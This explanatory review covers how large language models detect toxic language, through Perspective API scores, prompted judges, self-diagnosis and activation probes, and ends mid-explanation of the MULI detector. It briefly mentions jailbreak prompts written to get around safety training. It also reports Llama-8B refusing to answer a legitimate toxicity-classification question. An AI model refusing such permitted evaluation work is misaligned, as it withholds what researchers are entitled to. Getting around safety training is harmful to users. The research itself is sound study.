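# Do large language models know what toxic language is, and can that knowledge be used to evaluate text?

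## What toxicity is, how it is scored, and what it means for a model to know it

Toxic language is text that is rude, disrespectful, hateful or threatening. A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of writing. Much of that writing comes from the open web and includes some insults and slurs, which the models can reproduce. Many models can also label a sentence as an insult when asked, and researchers already use them to grade comments and check the output of other models. Whether such grades rest on knowledge depends on what one means by "toxicity" and "knowing", and neither word has an agreed definition.

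### Toxicity and its parts

For most of the past decade, researchers borrowed their working definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free text-scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered since 2017. A program sends the service a comment and receives a number between 0 and 1. According to *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the service's explanation of its scoring, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. This definition combines a description of the text with a guess about what readers will do.

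Perspective also scores narrower attributes, which the documentation of *perspective package*, a client program, briefly defines. An insult is an inflammatory or negative comment towards a person or group. Profanity is swearing or other obscene language. An identity attack is a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity, and a threat expresses an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence. Further scores cover sexually explicit text and severe toxicity, a stricter version of the main attribute that is less sensitive to friendly swearing. Jigsaw never explained how the attributes relate to one another or whether the list is complete. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts this omission among the service's basic faults.

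A sentence can have one of these attributes without the others. Someone who swears about hating Mondays is being profane but isn't attacking anyone. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, ran test cases like this through Perspective. Harmless profanity tended to receive a high toxicity score and a low identity-attack score, as did abuse aimed at an individual but not at a group they belong to. Stereotypes can attack a group without swearing or threats, as in the test case that begins "Women are so emotional and irrational". Hate-speech detectors were accurate on intense stereotypes but did poorly on mild ones. The identity-attack score detected hate speech more accurately than the toxicity score for all seven groups in the test; on texts about transgender people, the accuracies were 90% and 77%.

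Insults can also be phrased in friendly words. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, cite a post whose writer professes love and then adds, "I just prefer the straight part of you to the gay part." Psychologists call such slights microaggressions. Their wording can be entirely positive, a difficulty that *#ContextMatters* (2021) describes in tweets about women in politics. Han and Tsvetkov collected about 3,000 posts that most annotators had judged offensive to some group. The posts' average Perspective score was only 0.17, the same as for 10,000 random Reddit posts. Han and Tsvetkov chose the posts for their low scores, so the collection shows that many such texts exist but not how often Perspective misses them.

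Ordinary readers use the word "toxic" even more broadly. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 79 people how they decide whether a post is toxic. Around 60% mentioned insults, a third mentioned identity attacks or racism, 19% mentioned profanity, and 16% mentioned threats. About a tenth also counted comments that were merely unconstructive or off-topic.

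### Harmful requests

A harmful request is a prompt that asks a model for something dangerous or forbidden. It may be polite, such as a courteous question about how to get through a neighbour's front door without a key. A rude prompt can also be harmless, as when a user swears at a chatbot while asking for a pancake recipe.

Studies of language models often fail to distinguish toxicity from safety. Hartmann and colleagues found papers on the safety of language models that measured it with Perspective's toxicity score and didn't mention the mismatch. Filters for chatbots also combine the two. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, treats hate as one category alongside others such as elections and intellectual property, so Jin and colleagues had to isolate that category before they could compare it with other hate-speech detectors.

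Confusing toxic language with requests that a model refuses makes evidence about the model's knowledge unreliable. A model's refusal to explain how to pick a lock is not evidence of whether it can recognize an insult. Similarly, an internal signal that separates refused prompts from accepted ones may have nothing to do with rudeness.

### How Perspective turns a comment into a number

Three to ten paid raters read each training comment and mark whether it is toxic, according to a copy of the developer documentation in ModsysML's *Google*. The label is the share who say yes, so if six out of ten do, the label is 0.6. Jigsaw then trains a model to predict the label from the text alone. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single multilingual model that reads raw bytes instead of whole words, which makes it harder to evade with misspellings.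 Its training data was 38 million labelled records, most of them English.

A Perspective score thus predicts what share of readers would call a comment toxic. A comment scored 0.9 would strike more people as toxic than one scored 0.6, but it may be no more vicious.

Researchers disagree about whether the score can be read as a probability. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) read it as one in *RealToxicityPrompts* because Jigsaw calibrates the model, adjusting its raw outputs to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw did this on a dataset split evenly between toxic and non-toxic comments, which resembles no real forum. On evenly split data, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the comment is toxic. Where only one comment in twenty is toxic, the starting odds are one to nineteen instead of even, so the same score means odds of nine to nineteen,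 or a probability of about 32%. This assumes that toxic comments look alike in both places, and that harmless ones do too. Reading the score as a probability is therefore defensible for a balanced collection, but the score is far too high to be read that way for ordinary web text.

Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it commits to running the service until December 31, 2026, and offers no successor or help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training text for language models. They have archived its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to inspect old results, but not to score new text.

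One possible replacement for Perspective is the model judge, a language model that a researcher prompts to classify text. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives the model a written toxicity policy and has it label text "toxic" or "not toxic", or rate it from 1 to 5. The policy exempts academic discussion and quotation for analysis. Unlike Perspective, whose definition of toxicity was fixed in its training labels, a model judge uses a definition that anyone can rewrite in a minute, and its score depends on how the model interprets that definition.

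### RealToxicityPrompts

Much of the evidence about language models and toxicity is based on one dataset. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them with Perspective. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale (0 to 0.25, and so on), because a random sample would have contained little toxicity. They then split each sentence in half, into a prompt and its original continuation, and scored each half separately. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic, while about 77,000 count as non-toxic.

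Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. GPT-3 produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. For non-toxic prompts, the other four models ranged from 44% to 60%.

Those percentages are based on the most toxic of 25 attempts at each prompt. If all prompts were equally risky, a chance of under 3% of a toxic continuation on each attempt would be enough to reach 50%. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more, but fewer than a quarter of the prompts did, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are openings of sentences that turned toxic later. A model that continues such an opening with abuse is, in part, accurately predicting web text.

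The dataset's labels have also changed. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored it with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing version numbers. The dataset nonetheless stayed in use. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, includes its toxic prompts and uses Perspective to judge the completions.

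### What happens inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after one layer

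new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to it, information that an early layer extracts from a sentence, such as the presence of a slur, can remain available to every later layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To get a token's probability, it raises *e* to the power of that token's logit and divides the result by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

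A researcher can change this last step without changing the rest. Gehman and colleagues raised the logits of tokens they had found to be associated with non-toxic text, and in a separate experiment they barred GPT-2 from using any word on a list of profanities and slurs. Without either change, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation of a toxic prompt 88% of the time. Adjusting the logits lowered this to 80%. The word ban lowered it to 81%, which shows that little of GPT-2's toxicity comes from the listed words.

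The models in that experiment were base models, which have learned only to predict text. When given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with another question, as a web page might. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids harm. Public chatbots are instruction-tuned. This training can change a model's answers about an insult without changing the information in its vectors, but it can also teach the model new distinctions, so researchers need to check a finding about one kind of model on the other.

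### Three senses of knowing

In the most familiar sense, a model knows that a text is toxic if it answers correctly when asked. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, followed a sentence such as "I'm going to hunt you down!" with the question of whether it contains a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Showing that a model knows in this sense requires texts with trustworthy labels, including harmless ones that are easy to misjudge, such as a quoted slur, and answers that stay the same when the question is reworded. Schick and colleagues took their labels from Perspective, so a model that did well on their test agreed with Perspective, including its mistakes.

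Knowledge can also mean that toxicity can be read from the model's internal states, whether or not the model reports it. To test this, researchers record vectors from the residual stream while the model processes labelled texts, then train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell toxic texts from harmless ones. The probe should at least succeed on new texts. But the vectors also carry information about the words themselves, so a probe that detects only swear words will score well on most datasets. The probe should therefore also beat a classifier that sees only the words, preferably on texts with foul wording but harmless meaning, or the reverse.

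In the most demanding sense, a model knows what toxicity is if its internal information about toxicity changes what it writes. Correlations can't show this, so testing it requires altering the information and observing the output. One way is steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's vectors while it generates text. If the model uses the information about toxicity in that direction, the text should become more or less toxic and stay fluent, and an equally large change in a random direction should not have the same effect.

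None of these guarantees another. Schick and colleagues point out that self-diagnosis can begin only once the text exists, so a model may write a threat and then label it correctly. Even when a model answers correctly, a probe may not find toxicity in its vectors while it is simply reading, since the model may compute toxicity only when asked. A probe can also succeed on information that the later layers ignore and that never reaches the model's answers. Steering can mislead because a direction that makes swear words more likely will make the output ruder, even in a model that cannot tell a stereotype from a compliment. Finally, a linear probe may miss information that the model uses if it is too scattered across the model's components.

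Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from such experiments. Some, including Schick and colleagues, think you can ask a model whether a text is toxic and get a usable answer. Others think a model's internal states reveal more about toxicity than its answers do. A third group thinks only some models can judge toxicity, and only some kinds of it. Sceptics think that what looks like knowledge is mostly sensitivity to surface cues, such as swear words and the names of groups.

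## The view that a model can be asked whether text is toxic

The simplest way to use a language model's knowledge of toxicity is to ask it whether a text is toxic. The prompt needs only a sentence or two describing what to look for, whereas a conventional detector needs thousands of labelled comments. Supporters of this view think large models learned from their training text what insults and threats look like and how people talk about them, so a plain question is enough to elicit that knowledge. The early evidence for this was weaker than it looked. The evidence from current models is much stronger, although they also flag a lot of harmless text.

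### Self-diagnosis

Schick and colleagues' self-diagnosis method works on a model's own text or on another model's. The prompt consists of the text in quotation marks, a line such as "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?", and the word "Answer:". For other attributes, a short description replaces "a threat". Most of the descriptions are Perspective's definitions with small changes, such as "language" in place of "comment". Schick and colleagues did not tune the descriptions to the models.

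The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token then give a score:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" has 0.01, the score is 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. The formula ignores the remaining 96% of the probability, which belongs to other tokens. This is useful with a base model, which may be unlikely to produce either word but still give one a much higher probability than the other. Ranking texts by score needs no labelled data, but turning scores into labels requires a cut-off, which Schick and colleagues chose using 2,000 labelled development examples.

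Schick and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They also tested T5, a Google model that learns by filling gaps in text, at 2.8 billion and 11 billion parameters. The test texts were sentences GPT-2 had generated for RealToxicityPrompts. For each of six Perspective attributes, they took the 10,000 sentences with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and counted a sentence as having the attribute if its score was above 0.5.

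The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL, the largest version, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with Perspective's, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The largest T5 reached 87.3% accuracy and a correlation of 0.74. All the models had the same prompts and test texts, so the improvement within each family must come from what the larger models had learned, whether that was a concept of toxicity or just more bad words.

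Replacing "Yes" and "No" in the prompt with "true" and "false", or swapping single words in the question, made little difference. Removing the quotation marks around the text lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because they show the model where the text begins and ends. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost every model perform much worse.

In the most informative test, the prompt asked about "toxic language" without defining it. The smaller models fell to chance, but the larger ones still worked reasonably well. GPT2-XL did about as well as it had with a description. The T5 models did somewhat better with Perspective's wording, as expected, since Perspective also supplied the labels. The larger models had evidently already learned some of what "toxic" means.

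### Two objections to the test

Since the labels came from Perspective, the value of these results depends on how well Perspective agrees with people. Gehman and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.65 between Perspective's toxicity scores and human ratings on a small sample of texts. GPT2-XL's toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.64 with Perspective's. Schick and colleagues point out that the two figures are similar, but the similarity does not show that GPT2-XL is about as good a judge as Perspective. Even if both figures held for the same texts, the correlation between GPT2-XL and the human raters could be anything from −0.17 to 1.00. It would be 0.42 if the model had nothing in common with the raters beyond what Perspective captures.

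In another experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers judged continuations that GPT2-XL had written for 100 prompts known to provoke toxic text. They rated 39% of the continuations toxic, while Perspective classified 69% as toxic. A model that matched Perspective perfectly would therefore have flagged far more text than the crowdworkers did.

Schick and colleagues also made the task easier by using only texts from the top and bottom of the scale. This left out most of the borderline sentences, on which people disagree, and so raised both accuracy and correlation. The 87.3% is therefore an estimate of how well the largest T5 can separate blatant abuse from bland text, and the model would probably be less accurate on an ordinary comment section.

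Despite both objections, the result shows that the larger models had learned something relevant to toxicity. Perspective's labels are noisy but not random, and the models could not otherwise have predicted them from a one-line description. The smallest GPT-2 was given the same descriptions and failed. Schick and colleagues were confident enough in the result to build a second method on it, self-debiasing, which uses the model's own knowledge to make its writing less toxic. But the test could not show whether a prompted model would agree with people about ordinary posts.

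### Asking how probable the text is

Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, looked for a method better suited to a base model such as GPT-2 than asking it whether a comment is toxic. They gave the model an instruction such as "Write a text that contains hatespeech" and measured how probable the comment was as a continuation. They repeated this with the opposite instruction, and labelled the comment toxic if it was more probable after the first.

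Bayes' rule turns the two measurements into a probability of toxicity:

p(toxic | text) = p(text | toxic) × p(toxic) / [p(text | toxic) × p(toxic) + p(text | harmless) × p(harmless)].

Wang and Chang treat toxic and harmless texts as equally common, so p(toxic) and p(harmless) cancel out. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token in a 20-token comment is 10% more probable after the toxic instruction, the whole comment is 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times as probable, and its score is 6.7 / 7.7 = 0.87. Many small differences in probability can therefore add up, whereas self-diagnosis has to express all the evidence in one token. Like Perspective's scores, this score is too high where toxicity is rare. If one comment in twenty is toxic, it falls to about 0.26.

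Wang and Chang tested GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters, on three sets of social media posts with human labels. They measured macro-F1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag, with recall, the share of toxic texts that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for toxic texts and the F1 for harmless ones. Random guessing scored 0.50. The generative method scored 0.54 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 0.54 on HateXplain, and 0.48 on a set of offensive posts called Civility. Self-diagnosis scored 0.55, 0.50 and 0.53 on the same datasets. Showing the model a few unlabelled posts from each dataset to convey their style raised the generative scores to 0.60, 0.57 and 0.57. A list of bad words scored 0.65 on Civility, whose creators had found posts by searching for keywords.

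Both methods were also very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. HateXplain's hateful posts consist mainly of ethnic slurs, many aimed at Black people. The generative method scored 0.54 on this dataset with a prompt that mentioned ethnic slurs and insults to Black people, 0.43 with "hatespeech", and 0.39 with "offensive or toxic content". Wang and Chang wrote their best prompts after studying the datasets, so even these modest scores are inflated. GPT-2 also made some strange errors, such as labelling a computer's log entry about a failed password as toxic and missing a racist joke about cotton pickers.

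When tested on ordinary posts labeled by humans, a GPT-2 model showed little of the ability that self-diagnosis had suggested. But Wang and Chang found that the generative method improved with model size, and researchers have since been able to test models about a hundred times larger.

### How well current models do

Researchers can read an instruction-tuned chatbot's answer directly, without access to token probabilities. *PersonaHate* (2026), a study on generating training data for hate speech detectors, includes a broad comparison of models prompted without examples on four English datasets. HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech contain social media posts written by people, and HateBenchSet contains text generated by language models. The table gives the F1 for hate speech, in percent.

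| Model | HateXplain | HateBenchSet | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.1 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3 | 89.2 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6 | 89.0 | 78.1 | 65.8 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 83.6 | 88.4 | 77.8 | 62.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 87.1 | 69.9 | 48.0 | 73.1 |
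| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3 | 78.3 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 | 43.9 | 23.0 | 37.1 | 34.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 1.8 | 24.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 9.1 |

On an evenly split dataset, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%, so a score of 80% is good but not spectacular. Cardiff-RoBERTa, a small detector trained on 13 hate speech datasets, averaged 78.5%. Several general-purpose models did as well or better with only a prompt. The smallest models did very badly, and Qwen-2.5-0.5B must have missed nearly all the hate speech in the human-written datasets. The LATTE study checks whether a model can recognize a kind of toxicity before relying on its answers, and these failures are a good reason to do so.

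Among the large models, newer or more expensive ones were not reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on HateXplain but one of the worst on Measuring Hate Speech. Still, each of the six commercial models had an average accuracy between 81.9% and 84.5%. They seem to differ more in how hateful a post must be before they label it hateful than in how well they tell hateful posts from harmless ones. All the scores would probably have been lower on the full datasets, because the test left out posts labelled offensive but not hateful, which are the easiest to confuse with hate speech.

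The best evidence for asking models comes from a comparison with people in the same study. Four prompted language models and two moderation tools voted on whether machine-written texts were hateful, and a text counted as hateful if at least four of the six voted yes. Three human annotators then labelled 400 of the texts. The automatic vote matched the human majority on 87% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73 between the automatic vote and the human majority but averaged only 0.41 between pairs of annotators. When all three annotators agreed, the automatic vote matched them on 276 of 281 texts. Majority votes vary less than individual judgements, so the kappa comparison slightly favours the machines. Still, the result would be hard to explain if the models had not learned much of what people mean by hate speech.

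Subtle texts are still harder to classify. In *Integrated Framework for LLM Evaluation with Answer Generation* (2025), Llama3-70B classified 91.3% of texts correctly on a dataset of hateful and offensive language, but only 77.7% on ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset that concentrates on implicit hate. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on other texts from the same datasets reached 94.8% and 89.4%. Some of its lead may come from having learned how each dataset was labelled, but the gap on ToxiGen is large enough to suggest that models can do better than they do when simply asked whether a text is toxic.

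### Too many false alarms

When prompted models are wrong, it is often because they call harmless text toxic. In a trial on HateXplain, the four prompted judges from *PersonaHate* caught 94% to 98% of the hateful posts, but 28% to 39% of the posts they flagged were not hateful.

The problem is worse where toxicity is less common. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had models label comments from news sites, using the same question and definitions as human raters. For 7.6% of the comments, at least half of the raters called the comment toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of the comments, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample. Even if Haiku had caught every toxic comment, about two thirds of its flags would have contradicted the raters. Yue and Vance also scored Qwen2.5-7B by the probability it gave to answers that mean "toxic", much as in self-diagnosis. With a cut-off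 of one half, it flagged 57% of the comments.

A better cut-off solves only part of this problem. Yue and Vance also had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100, then flagged the highest-rated ones, matching the number that the raters had called toxic. Haiku's kappa with the raters was then 0.31. Because so few comments were flagged, Haiku and the raters agreed on about 90% of all comments, but the raters had called only about 36% of Haiku's flagged comments toxic. Most comments had only four raters, so some of the disagreement is due to noise in the human labels. Haiku's own errors are mostly not random, since only 2.4% of its flags changed when it labelled a sample again. One consistent source of error is the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that addressed nobody and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

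Hate speech is rarer still on a whole platform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses a representative sample of all public tweets from one day in 2022. Annotators found that 0.29% were hateful, on average across eight languages. GPT-5.1, given a detailed definition and told not to count general profanity, found a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision.

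Even a capable detector can have low precision when hateful tweets are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among 10,000 tweets, 29 are hateful, so it catches about 26 of them but also flags about 199 harmless ones, and its precision is 12%. On a dataset that is half hateful, its precision would be 98%. GPT-5.1 also answered only 0 or 1, so Tonneau and colleagues could not raise a cut-off to keep only its most confident flags, as they could have with a score like the one in self-diagnosis.

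### What a definition changes

Researchers can give a model a written definition so that it applies their standard, but this does not consistently improve results. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) assembled definitions of hate speech from interchangeable parts and gave them to three models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Every definition improved Flan-T5's macro-F1, by up to four points. Mistral improved from 56.1% to 62.2% on a deliberately difficult dataset when the definition listed characteristics such as race and religion, possible consequences, and implicit forms of hate. On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, Llama-3 scored 84.8% without a definition and between 76.0% and 80.1% with one. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 had already seen HateCheck in training, in which case its higher score without a definition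 is partly due to memory.

Adding a clause to a definition can reduce one kind of error but increase another. When Melis and colleagues told Mistral that offensive remarks about someone's personality or opinions are not hate speech, its error rate on misleading but harmless sentences fell from 35% to 23%, but its error rate on hate speech with altered spelling rose from 21% to 29%. Some errors were much harder to reduce. Llama-3, the best of the three models on HateCheck, misclassified 94% of the sentences that quote or mention hate speech to condemn it.

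Telling a model what does not count as hate speech can improve its answers. In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Llama2-7B gained almost nothing from a definition of hate speech alone, but adding a definition of non-hate speech raised its F1 by an average of 7%. The second definition probably helped because the model had been answering "hate speech" far too often. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt brought no considerable improvement.

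A model can also seem not to recognize toxic language when it is following the definition in its prompt. The prompt for the judges in *PersonaHate* lists race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and origin, but not age or political views. In a test on newer topics, DeepSeek V4-Flash had an F1 of 82.8% for anti-Asian hate, 10.4% for ageism and 2.5% for posts about the Capitol riot. If its prompt contained the same list, leaving many of the posts in the last two groups unflagged was consistent with its instructions.

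The form of the answer seems to matter less. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, asked GPT-4o about comments that human annotators had found harmless, once as a yes-or-no question and once as a rating from 1 to 5. With both prompts, roughly half of its false alarms were on comments with no offensive term. Across eleven models, larger models tended to raise fewer false alarms than smaller ones in the same family.

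### Asking for reasons

Another way to improve a prompt is to ask the model to reason step by step before it labels the text. This could help most with implicit abuse. For a remark like "He's one of those people", the model can write out which group the speaker means and what the phrase implies, then use that to choose a label. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, concludes that such reasoning significantly improves performance on nuanced datasets. It also describes HateCOT, a collection of over 52,000 abusive texts with written explanations. Training on HateCOT helps models generalize to unfamiliar kinds of abuse. It is less clear how much asking for reasoning improves the accuracy of the newest models, since many of them reason before answering anyway.

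The reasons a model gives are poor evidence of how it reached its verdict. Wang and colleagues had GPT models explain their false alarms, and the answers were generic. For "Can you read?", a model wrote that the speaker probably wanted to belittle someone's intelligence. The researchers had asked why the comment was toxic, which encouraged the model to invent a reason, but a moderator checking a flag would naturally ask the same question.

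Smaller models can fail in more obvious ways. In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), Ministral-8B received a text labelled non-toxic and had to add any missing reasons for that label. It replied that the text used derogatory language about Islam. Llama-8B, asked whether a statement that excused sexual violence was toxic, answered that it could not generate toxic text. A scoring program would record this refusal as a missing answer or an error, but the model most likely refused because it detected the abuse, which is what the question was meant to test.

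## The view that internal states show more than the model's answers

A one-word answer leaves out most of what a model computes about a text. Before the model answers "Yes" or "No", it produces a vector for every token at every layer, and two texts that get the same answer can have different vectors. The model can also fail to give a correct answer for reasons that have little to do with whether it recognizes toxic language, as when Llama-8B refused to judge a statement excusing sexual violence. Some researchers therefore ignore the answer and train a small classifier on the vectors, or on the full list of logits.

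These classifiers often work very well. It is harder to show that the model's own answer lacked the information, because the classifier has also learned a particular dataset's cutoff from labelled examples. Most of the experiments concern harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about toxic language.

### How to train a toxicity probe

A toxicity probe learns from the residual-stream vectors that a model produces at one layer while it reads labelled texts. Texts differ in length, so the first step is to reduce each text to a single vector. One way is to average over the tokens:

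x = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T,

where h₁ to h_T are the vectors at the text's T tokens. Another is to keep only the last one, x = h_T. Logistic regression then turns x into a probability:

s = w · x + b

p(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Here w contains one weight for each number in the vector, and b is a constant. Each toxic training text adds a penalty of −ln p, and each harmless one adds −ln(1 − p), so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average penalty and leaves the language model unchanged.

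A probe that reads a vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable values. That is generally enough to separate 1,000 training texts perfectly, even if their labels were random. Researchers therefore usually penalize large weights, and they measure accuracy on texts kept out of training.

A probe depends on its training labels as much as on the model's internal vectors. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes probes for a model's own writing. The model responds to toxic online comments with up to 64 tokens, and a separate classifier labels each response toxic if it scores at least 0.5. A probe that matched these labels perfectly would also reproduce the classifier's mistakes. A well-known GPT-2 probe, from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), was instead trained on a Jigsaw dataset of 561,808 labelled comments.

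*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests whether probes detect more than wording by comparing them with word-based classifiers on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. The comparison uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best word-based classifier reached 0.73 and the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93, although the probes' lead shrank on a new dataset.

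A linear probe can also miss information that depends on how the numbers in the vector combine. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adds terms that multiply these numbers together, so that two numbers can jointly count as evidence even if neither does alone. This raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for some models and categories of harmful prompt.

### Which layer and which token

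Middle layers usually work best for detecting harmful content. Jiao, Liu and colleagues found in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) that the average F1 of single-layer probes on Qwen3-4B peaked at around 79% in the middle layers. Tillman and Mossing reported in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) that the best layer in GPT-4o was about three quarters of the way through. The usual explanation is that early layers mostly represent words and grammar, middle layers represent meaning, and the last layers prepare the choice of the next token.

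Toxic language may differ from harmful requests. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues examined more than 20 models and found that information about the toxicity of the input was especially strong in the lower layers. This may be because many insults are recognizable from their words, whereas a model has to work out what a user wants before it can recognize a harmful request.

The pooling method, which combines the signals from individual tokens, determines how much a short insult counts in a long text. If one token in a hundred carries a strong signal and the others carry none, averaging divides the signal by a hundred. Taking the maximum preserves it, but one misleading token can cause a false alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a compromise for checking text as a model writes it. The detector computes w · h + b at every token and averages the results over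 a sliding window of recent tokens, so a single odd token rarely triggers it.

The last token's vector can draw on the whole text through attention. Tillman and Mossing found that this vector worked substantially better than an average of rescaled vectors. But Jiao and colleagues got good results with averages, so the best choice seems to depend on the model and the data.

The choice of last token also affects what a probe detects in a chatbot, because a few fixed tokens follow the user's instruction to mark where the model's turn begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors at the end of the instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt. The vectors at the end of the instruction grouped by whether it was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, so a harmful instruction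 that the model accepted looked like a harmless one. A probe at the end of the prompt may therefore be detecting refusal.

A detector can also use every layer. *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ToxicDetector, which compares prompts with short descriptions of toxic aims written with the help of a language model. At each layer, it takes the prompt's last-token vector and records the largest inner product with the descriptions' vectors. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from these numbers. The detector reached 96.4% accuracy on RealToxicityPrompts with a false positive rate of 2%. That dataset consists of ordinary web text, but Liu and colleagues also count a polite request for bomb-making instructions as toxic.

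### MULI: from refusals to logits

*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) introduced MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), a detector that reads the logits for the first token of a model's response. In the paper, "toxic prompts" are those that may lead a model to produce a harmful response, and they include many harmful requests. A quarter of the toxic prompts in the main test set are jailbreaks, which people write to get around a model's safety training.

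The idea behind MULI is that safety training leaves a trace even when it fails. A model may comply with a bad prompt but still give words such as "Sorry" a higher logit than it would after a harmless prompt. Hu and colleagues first looked for this trace by sampling 100 responses to each prompt and counting those that began with a typical refusal phrase:

probability of refusal = refusals / 100.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the rate at which Llama 2 refused a prompt could show that the prompt was toxic. They used 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. With the best cut-off, the refusal rate classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly. But when they allowed only one false alarm among the harmless prompts, it caught no toxic ones. Llama 2 apparently refused some harmless prompts every time, so no cut-off could separate them from the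 toxic prompts.

Sampling is also slow, whereas a model computes the probabilities of all possible first tokens in a single pass. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the count with the probability that the response starts with a refusal token:

probability of a refusal token = p("Sorry") + p("Cannot") + p("I") + …

"I" is on the list because responses that start with it often continue with "cannot". When Hu and colleagues split the prompts at the median, the refusal count and the probability of "Sorry" alone classified 86% of them the same way. The logits worked better than the probabilities. The logit of "I" alone identified 24 of the 100 toxic prompts with no false positives.

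The final version uses every token in the vocabulary, not just a few that the researchers picked by hand. For each possible first token i, MULI computes the log-odds

aᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

and rescales them using the token's mean and standard deviation in the training data. It then adds them up with learned weights:

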